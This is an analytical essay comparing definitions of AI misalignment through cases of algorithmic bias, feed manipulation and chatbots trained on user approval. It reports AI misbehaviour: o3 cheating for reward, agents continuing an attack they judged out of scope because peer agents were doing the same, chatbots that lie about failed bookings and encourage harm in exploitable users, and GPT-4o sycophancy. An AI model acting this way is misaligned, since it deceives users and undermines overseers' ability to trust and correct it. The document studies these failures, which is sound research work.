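A reinforcement learner in a simulator can change its surroundings, so someone has to check what it does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person who watches a run can tell whether it is acceptable. If a fraction δ of all runs are bad, the chance that m randomly chosen runs all look fine is (1 − δ)ᵐ. With one bad run in a hundred, the chance of seeing 300 good ones in a row is about 5%. But the assumption can fail. If people are happier when they are less intelligent, a chatbot rewarded for making people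 happy might learn to slowly make them less intelligent, and someone reading its conversations might never notice.

In 2020 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claimed that the overwhelming majority of deployed machine learning systems were not strategic. This was plausible for programs that label pictures or translate text, but it no longer covers the leading models, which learn first from data and then through reinforcement learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned about this combination when the reinforcement learning happens in the real world. Developers can do much of it in closed environments instead, but this is safe only if the people or programs checking the results catch bad behaviour. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat because cheating had earned it rewards in training.

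Agents also raise a problem for the definition, which considers only what a system does while it is learning. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue, partly because its "peers" were doing the same. If those agents had behaved acceptably throughout training, the definition would put their attack in the same class as binge-watching. To be useful for today's agents, a definition has to cover the plans a system makes after training too.

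### The same cases under each definition

The table shows which definitions would count each of six cases as misaligned. It assumes that the voice-cloning tool's makers wanted it to produce convincing voices, and that the feed holds its users' attention exactly as its owner wants but also makes them more polarised. "Knowing harm" is Shah and colleagues' definition.

| | Losing chess program | CoastRunners boat | Chatbot's falsehood | Fraudster's voice tool | Owner's feed | Paperclip maximiser |
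|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | no | unclear | depends | no | no | yes |
| Dung's definition | no | yes | depends | no | no | yes |
| Task reliability | yes | yes | yes | no | no | only later |
| Social judiciousness | no | no | depends | yes | yes | only later |
| Takeover avoidance | no | no | no | no | depends | yes |
| Strategic misalignment | no | yes | depends | no | depends | depends |
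| Knowing harm | no | no | depends | no | no | only later |

Only the task reliability definition treats a lack of skill as misalignment and so counts the chess program as misaligned. This loses a useful distinction, because the chess program and the boat's agent need different fixes. The chess program needs to play better. More skill would probably make the boat's agent better at circling, so its designers need to change the reward.

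Intent alignment doesn't clearly classify the boat, because Christiano doubts that the question makes sense for a system too simple to recognise what its operator wants. The boat's behaviour doesn't count as knowing harm, because it hurt nobody and the boat couldn't have known what OpenAI wanted. It counts as strategic, since the boat changed what happened in the game to get more points, and anyone watching would have seen that it wasn't racing.

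The chatbot's column has the most uncertain answers because the same false sentence can have different causes. Christiano and Dung would need to know whether the chatbot was trying to tell the truth, and Shah and colleagues whether it knew the answer was wrong. Under social judiciousness, the answer depends on whether the falsehood contributes to a harmful trend, such as the spread of misinformation.

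The definitions classify the voice tool and the feed differently because they use different people's wishes as the standard. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as relative to a principal, the person or group a system is meant to serve. The feed can then be aligned with its owner and misaligned with its users at the same time. This approach doesn't settle whose wishes should count, which is a moral and political question.

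Small changes to the facts about the feed would also change the answers. If its designers wanted to improve users' wellbeing and used clicks as a proxy, as Dung suggests they may have, the feed would be misaligned by his definition too. It would be agnostic if it learned from stored records, but could be strategic if it kept learning from live users. If it optimises for compulsive use, Jha and colleagues' wording of takeover avoidance might include it, although a feed is not capable of a takeover.

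Every definition can classify the paperclip maximiser as misaligned, but some may do so too late. While it is weak and runs the factory well, it meets the standard of task reliability and does no social harm. If it learned in a simulator and behaved well there, it would even count as non-strategic. Intent alignment, Dung's definition and takeover avoidance would classify it as misaligned from the start, because they concern its aims. These definitions would still be hard to apply in time because of the treacherous turn.

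## Whether biased systems are misaligned

Whether a biased system is misaligned depends largely on how it became biased. Here, a system is biased if it treats one group worse than another without good reason. This differs from the statistical bias that Hägele and colleagues measured. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces bias to different stages of building and using a system. The training data may leave some people out, or it may accurately describe an unjust world. Designers may choose the wrong thing to predict, and operators may use a system in a setting it doesn't suit.

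### Where the bias comes from

Jha and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's work as an example of unrepresentative data. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The researchers couldn't inspect the companies' training data, but they found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of face photographs and 86% of another. If the training data was similar, the programs lacked an ability their makers would have wanted them to have, and more varied photographs would help.

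Better sampling doesn't help when the data accurately records an unfair society. Bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, may be an example. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the model 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It advanced applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. In an earlier field experiment, the gap at 108 large American companies was 1.6 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model reproduced a pattern in its pre-training text. If so, it did what pre-training rewards, and a model that predicted text more accurately might be just as biased.

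The third source is a badly chosen target. Health systems in the United States use a commercial program to identify patients who need extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The program predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were, and unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients. Correcting this bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

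This case is the most like the ones that worried Bostrom and Russell, because the program optimised a proxy for what people wanted. It would have been biased even if it had predicted costs perfectly. It was also misaligned by Dung's definition if its designers wanted it to find the sickest patients.

COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, illustrates unsuitable use. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that in Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of the women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men rated high-risk. A judge who treated a high-risk rating the same for both sexes would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. The fault lies mostly with the county, and no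 change to the program's goal would have fixed it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's findings about race became much better known. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher-risk. It compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the black defendants as low-risk. Both kinds of error therefore favoured white defendants.

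In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now equivant) rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a higher-risk rating meant much the same thing for black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a rating reoffended. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports the company's view that a test can't be biased if it is right equally often for every group.

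A flaw in ProPublica's data doesn't explain the disagreement. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed how often a higher-risk rating was right but had little effect on the error rates ProPublica complained about.

ProPublica asked how likely COMPAS was to flag a person who would not reoffend, while Northpointe asked how likely a person flagged by COMPAS was to reoffend. The first question matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend, and the second to a judge who must rely on the score alone.

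In 2016 four groups of researchers, working separately, found that a score generally can't meet both standards if one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose, for example, that a score catches 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
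| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the score flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders the score flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both. But people in the first group who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. Then:

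false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

If v and c are the same for both groups, the false-positive rates can be equal only if p is the same too. In the example, p / (1 − p) is 1 for the first group and about 0.43 for the second. In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides.

A court could equalise the false-positive rates in the example by flagging another 160 people in the second group who won't reoffend. This would help nobody, and only 39% of the flags in that group would then be right. Working with the real data, Chouldechova instead changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often for black and white defendants. According to ProPublica, the share of flags that were right rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants and stayed at 59% for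 white defendants. But the same score no longer meant the same thing for everyone, and Chouldechova said "you would have to treat people differently."

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. They also wanted both groups to have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average among people who don't. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the scores predict perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a human judge who estimated the risks would face the same trade-off.

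### What obedience would leave unsolved

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." Even if a court had a system that did exactly what it was told, the court would still have to decide which kind of fairness it wanted, and people who preferred the other kind would still call the system biased. Part of the COMPAS dispute is therefore a conflict between human values, and aligning the system better with the court's wishes wouldn't remove it.

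The choice also depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a flag adds a year in jail, people in the example who would not have reoffended serve an average of 4.8 extra months in the first group and about 2.1 in the second. If a flag instead gets someone a place on a helpful programme, the first group benefits from its higher false-positive rate.

But a conflict of values doesn't explain everything that was wrong with COMPAS. In the example, the score wrongly flags 320 people, and a more accurate score would wrongly flag fewer in both groups. The reoffending rates may also be misleading, because ProPublica's data recorded arrests rather than offences. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, some of the difference in p comes from the police. The theorem shows that a court must choose between standards of fairness, but it doesn't justify using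 bad data or a poor predictor.

### Bias in language models

Language models are now used for the same kinds of decisions as risk scores. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

A model can pass direct tests of bias and still discriminate. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotyped answer but didn't contain enough information to answer them. GPT-4 correctly said the information was insufficient 98% of the time. The researchers then had it write short profiles of two job candidates, one Black and one White, and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the White candidate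 as the executive. Across eight models, they found biased decisions for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI's models had already become better at passing direct tests of bias. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared four OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that explicit bias fell with each successive model, while implicit bias persisted and sometimes grew.

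Developers can also mistake good results in a simple test for a solution. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet not to discriminate, and the models showed little bias in simple hiring tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Their written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and no sign of the bias.

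Gao and colleagues found a similar reversal. Of the 14 models they tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for the original bias. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender, so later training may have removed the newer bias too.

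The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Ten of the 12 later models in Gao and colleagues' gender test favoured women when they chose whom to call back. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five mostly older models favoured men when they estimated salaries. The models were given male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and both versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

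Part of this gap came from the wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when they played a senior hiring expert.

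Training can introduce a bias as well as remove one. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants with suitable skills, but 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. It also made different companies' models decide alike more often, so applicants rejected by one model are less able to turn to an employer that uses another. The rate of systemic exclusion, in which applicants are rejected wherever they apply, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

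Models can even form biases that aren't in their training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups with no real differences. The models learned from a few early results and then explored too little, rarely trying other groups for a job once one group had done it well. They divided the work less fairly than human participants did, and newer and larger models were worse. Most attempted fixes had little effect, but rewarding the models for exploring helped.

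### How bias differs from superhuman misalignment

None of this shows a system pursuing a goal against people. COMPAS only produces a score. The hiring models are a little less clear, because hiding applicants' names doesn't always stop them from discriminating. Karvonen and Marks found that they can infer race from a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. This may be because colleges and names are both associated with race in the training data, which is a simpler explanation than the models deliberately working around the missing names. The experiments also provide no evidence that the models look for other ways to keep a group out of work when someone blocks their decisions, as a model with that goal would.

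The biased systems don't resist correction either, although correction can fail. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns in models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint. This cut the bias to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The models did nothing to prevent the change, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence would have a reason to hide the pattern or stop the researchers. With COMPAS, the resistance came from an institution, Broward County, which told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores even after researchers had explained the problem.

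Greater capability has mixed effects on bias. It should help a face recognition program that makes too many mistakes, and Kleinberg and colleagues' proof implies that a perfect predictor of reoffending would meet all their fairness standards at once. It wouldn't help a hospital program whose target is cost. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that neither size nor performance explained the degree of bias in models that handle both images and text. By contrast, greater capability would only make a paperclip maximiser more dangerous.

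The harms also fall on different people. Bias harms some groups more than others, and may benefit the rest by reducing their competition. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, the rate of systemic exclusion after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on an applicant's race, gender and age. An employer may have little reason to fix a bias that harms only the people it rejects. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who built it. This gives AI developers a strong personal reason to prevent it, but that helps only if they recognise the danger in time.

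### What bias says about installing values

Bias is still relevant to superhuman systems despite these differences. Christian, who regards work on present and future failures as one project, could reply that a biased model can reveal a problem with developers' methods even if it isn't hostile. Developers have known about racial and gender bias for years, can measure it, and have legal and commercial reasons to remove it. If they still can't do so reliably, they may also fail to give a much more capable system the values that would make it safe. Karvonen and Marks similarly argue that if fixes for such well-understood biases are fragile, we should worry about how common other biases are and whether anyone would detect them.

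One objection is that some of this evidence reflects disagreement about what developers should train their systems to do. A company that wants to help groups who have suffered discrimination might welcome the reversal that Gao and colleagues found, although Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair. People disagree much less about whether an AI should seize power. Training an AI not to do so could therefore have a clearer target, even if the result is harder to test.

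The objection is weaker against Karvonen and Marks's experiment, because they explicitly told the models not to let race or gender affect their decisions. The instruction seemed to work in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. Developers of a superhuman system would also have to rely on tests that differ from the situations they care about, and they could tolerate far fewer failures. A hiring program that treats 2% of applicants unfairly does real harm, but people can find the fault and compensate those applicants. They might not get that chance with a system that tried to take power in 2% of the situations where it could succeed.

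The internal edits are more encouraging, since they worked in realistic settings where instructions had failed. But Karvonen and Marks knew which biases they were looking for and had examples that let them find race and gender inside the models. Developers would find it much harder to edit out a bad goal this way if nobody had thought to look for it.

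## Manipulation by systems trained on clicks and approval

A social media feed is scored on what people click, so it could raise its score by finding posts they already like or by changing what they like. A chatbot trained on its users' approval could likewise give answers they already like or change what they like. A biased hiring program, by contrast, would not improve its score by changing the people it judges. A system that changed people to improve its score would be treating them much as Bostrom's superintelligence would, as part of a world it can rearrange. This makes manipulation the present-day harm that is hardest to separate from superhuman misalignment.

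Manipulation means influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement, or that they would reject if they understood what was happening. Sometimes the manipulator is a person, such as a campaigner who misuses a chatbot to write convincing lies. Sometimes a company knows that its feed makes people angry and leaves it unchanged because angry people stay longer. Sometimes a system learns to manipulate people when its designers didn't want it to. By Dung's definition, the system itself is misaligned only in this last case.

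Accidental manipulation can become deliberate if a company discovers that its feed has learned to provoke people and leaves it alone for the sake of revenue. Some users suspect that platforms work this way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. Their comments suggested that platforms rank posts by engagement because it suits the platforms, not because it reflects what users value. These comments are evidence only of what users believe about companies' intentions.

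### Russell's claim about predictable users

In *Human Compatible*, Russell described a form of manipulation that needs no human manipulator. He argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will change people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than just show them what they already like, because it can get more clicks from a person whose choices it can foresee. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards extremes. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes his statement that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which here means the user's mind. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, it doesn't matter which opinions the user adopts, as long as they are strong and distinctive.

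To gain clicks by changing a user's views, a feed algorithm has to plan ahead. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 50% of the posts a feed normally shows her. If the feed instead shows her 20 extreme posts, she clicks on only 30% of them, but afterwards she clicks on 80% of the posts that confirm her new views. Over 100 posts, the normal feed gets 50 clicks and the radicalising one gets 6 + 64 = 70. An algorithm that maximised only the chance of the next click would never show her the extreme posts, because she is less likely to click on them. An algorithm would show them if it also counted later clicks and had learned how the posts it shows change what she clicks on later.

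Twitter's feed seems to have been closer to the short-sighted kind. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the feed predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes. These predictions don't cover how a tweet might change its reader. The network that Facebook used to time its notifications, which Christian compared to an Atari player, was trained with reinforcement learning and could take later rewards into account. In theory, changing users could therefore have increased its reward, but this isn't evidence that it did change them.

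In 2021 a reader of Russell's book accepted that a sophisticated enough system would manipulate people like this, but asked for evidence that any existing system did. The reader suspected that a system would gain very little from making people more predictable, compared with random variation and with what it would gain from showing them things they already wanted. The reader also argued that a recommendation can give people new information without changing their preferences. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel through a recommendation will click on its later videos, but she may have wanted such videos all along.

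Users could also become more predictable without any planning. Ashton and Franklin point out that recommenders show popular items to more people, which makes those items even more popular, and that people come to like what they see often. Together these effects could make users' tastes narrower and more alike. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a related accident, in which a platform's temporary campaign for the social good changed what users engaged with. The recommender learned from the change, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. So even proof that feeds make people more predictable wouldn't confirm Russell's mechanism.

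### What the feed experiments found

A full test of Russell's claim would have to show that an algorithm changes what users want, that this makes them more predictable, and that the algorithm scores better as a result. The main experiments test only parts of this.

Milli and colleagues found that clicks are a poor proxy for what people want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Yet users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. The study was a snapshot, so it can't show whether the feed had changed anyone.

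Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week during an election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Some users saw about 91% fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. They ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while users who saw more of these posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Users' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not measurably afterwards. The experiment didn't test how long the change in warmth lasted.

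*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and longer experiment, led from Russell's research centre. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X saw either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives that favoured constructive or informative posts. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees, but reduced a broader index of polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and users reported slightly worse experiences with them.

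Both experiments show that what people see can change how they feel. But researchers chose the changes, so neither experiment shows that a platform's algorithm finds such changes on its own. One result suggests that feeds have limited control over their users. On X, the alternative rankings increased the time people spent on the site by 0.32 minutes a day. If X's algorithm had learned to change people to increase engagement, it should have been harder for another ranking to increase that time, although X may not optimise for time alone.

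*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) provides evidence that people's tastes are hard to change. An Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced its personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users, whom Kalra compared with 6 million others. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw slightly more. This is what we would expect if the algorithm had mostly been following people's tastes.

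The random feed also cut the time people spent on the platform by 35%. Users who saw a toxic post became 18% more likely to share it, and those most interested in such posts went looking for them. In a survey, the political attitudes of the two groups were indistinguishable. Kalra estimates that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. The model behind this estimate assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't prove that they are.

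Switching an algorithm off may also be the wrong way to test its effects, because it doesn't undo what the algorithm has already done. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative overall about policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

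Gauthier and colleagues think this happened partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so a temporary change in exposure can last without any change in preferences. Opinions did change, but not in the way Russell described. The algorithm moved them in one direction rather than towards both extremes, and it had no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. The people who switched it on had originally chosen to do without it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

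Brief exposure seems to have less effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Altering video recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" had little effect on polarization. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects over years.

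The 2021 objection therefore still stands. There is now good evidence that feeds change what people see, and some evidence that they change opinions and feelings a little. None of these experiments found an algorithm changing people's preferences to make them more predictable.

### A score that leaves something out

A feed could do serious harm without changing what anyone wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about. In the paper's example, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the community's wellbeing. She leaves wellbeing out of the objective because it is extremely hard to measure, and she leaves out variety too. Because users have limited attention, the feed eventually has to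 sacrifice wellbeing and variety to increase revenue and engagement.

A simpler example has only two qualities. Suppose a feed divides 2 units between engagement, x, and wellbeing, y, and the true value of the result is:

value = ln x + ln y

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The feed's score depends only on x, so the feed keeps moving units from y to x.

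| | Engagement x | Wellbeing y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.29 |
| Halfway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Later | 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.66 |

The feed helps people at first because they had too little engagement. After the halfway point, every improvement in the score makes them worse off, and the true value falls without limit as y approaches zero. A company that looked only at the early results would conclude that its score worked well.

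Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete proxy will eventually cause this kind of harm if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one quality the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough for the harm to occur. In the example, a law that kept y from falling below 0.8 would stop the feed at x = 1.2, where the value is −0.04 and people are still better off than at the start. The proof doesn't establish whether real feeds meet the conditions, and the model treats people's preferences as fixed.

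The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest rely on people staying in control. A designer could forbid the feed from changing anything its score omits. In the example, this would protect wellbeing, but the feed could never improve on its starting point because it has no spare units. Alternatively, she could keep revising the score to favour whatever people currently need most. At the start, a little more engagement is worth three times as much as a little more wellbeing, but by the halfway point they are worth the same, so she should stop the feed there.

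This second remedy works only if the feed changes things slowly enough for her to respond and doesn't stop her from revising the score. Both are fairly safe assumptions about a feed, but not about a superintelligence.

### Chatbots that learn to please

There is stronger evidence that chatbots can learn to manipulate users without being asked to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug abuse and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim it had booked a flight when the booking tool had failed, since users couldn't see the error.

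In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no deterioration. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Paid raters are somewhat less exposed to this targeting, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

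Another of the tests comes closer to Russell's mechanism than flattery does, because the model learned to change what people did in a way that raised its later score. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could lead them to give higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead. But the conversations had only two steps, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. When they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

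Correcting the model was difficult. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model still gave harmful advice in therapy-like conversations, though it did better on safety tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the data. With this filter, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. It could have learned this without trying to outwit the researchers, because training favoured any behaviour that earned approval and got past the filter.

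The main weakness of these experiments is that they used simulated users. But in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered real users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's rewards. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

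OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and started withdrawing the update on 28 April. The withdrawal took about a day.

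*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far chatbots can change people's minds, which neither case shows. Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what a person could do with AI, not what a model would do unasked. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and those told to rely on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

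These effects look much larger than those of the feed experiments, but most were measured straight after a conversation about a single issue. There was also little support for some common fears. Giving a model personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points, and training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6.

Selecting replies for persuasiveness made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind, and had the chatbot send the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Today's models are much more capable than any in the experiments, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

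A true and relevant argument can persuade someone without manipulating them. But the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The second model's predictions rewarded changes of mind whether or not the claims were true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would lead us to expect a side effect like this loss of accuracy.

### How close this comes to superhuman misalignment

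Like the superintelligence that Bostrom feared, feeds and chatbots optimize scores that leave out things people care about, and they can sometimes score better by changing a person than by serving her. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also behaved well with most users and badly with the few who would reward it for doing so. This resembles a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its developers, but the chatbot had only learned that different answers pleased different people.

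These systems showed little long-range planning. There was no sign of it in the feed experiments, and the clearest chatbot example covers only two steps of a conversation. None of the systems tried to prevent people from correcting it, and all of them were far too limited to disempower anyone. A program that can only rank posts can't seize a power station, even if its designers gave it a bad score to maximize.

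The two problems are hardest to tell apart when manipulation affects the evidence that people use to correct a system. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring program may complain, but a flattering chatbot pleases the people whose ratings help decide whether the company releases it. Ashton and Franklin describe a similar difficulty with systems that learn from users' behaviour. When such a system seems to satisfy people, it may be impossible to know whether it is serving them well or has changed their preferences. GPT-4o's flattery probably helped it get released, though nothing suggests that it flattered people for that purpose. The only warning came from testers who didn't rely on the ratings.

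## What changes when a system is more capable than its overseers

The testers who felt that GPT-4o's update was slightly off could read its answers and judge them. People overseeing a system much more capable than they are might not be able to. Writers who treat superhuman misalignment as a different kind of problem also point out that such a system could anticipate attempts to correct it, that its failure might be permanent, and that it could do harm without a human wrongdoer. Bias and manipulation already have some of these features in a weaker form.

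*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its users couldn't reliably tell whether the code does what they asked, or even whether it is safe to run. Dung imagines a system that is better at science than we are and writes papers for us. We might struggle to tell its real discoveries from ones it made up.

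Judging the output of present-day systems can be hard too. One rejected application can't show that a hiring program is biased, so Gao and colleagues used thousands of matched pairs. But researchers know what equal treatment looks like, so they can measure the bias if they collect enough data. Manipulation is closer to the superhuman case because an answer may mislead the person rating it. A company can usually find an expert who knows better than its raters, but it would have nobody to ask if the system knew more than every expert.

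Some work is hard to do but easy to check. A program can verify every step of a computer-checkable proof, however capable the system that found it, but no program can verify that an economic policy will make people's lives better.

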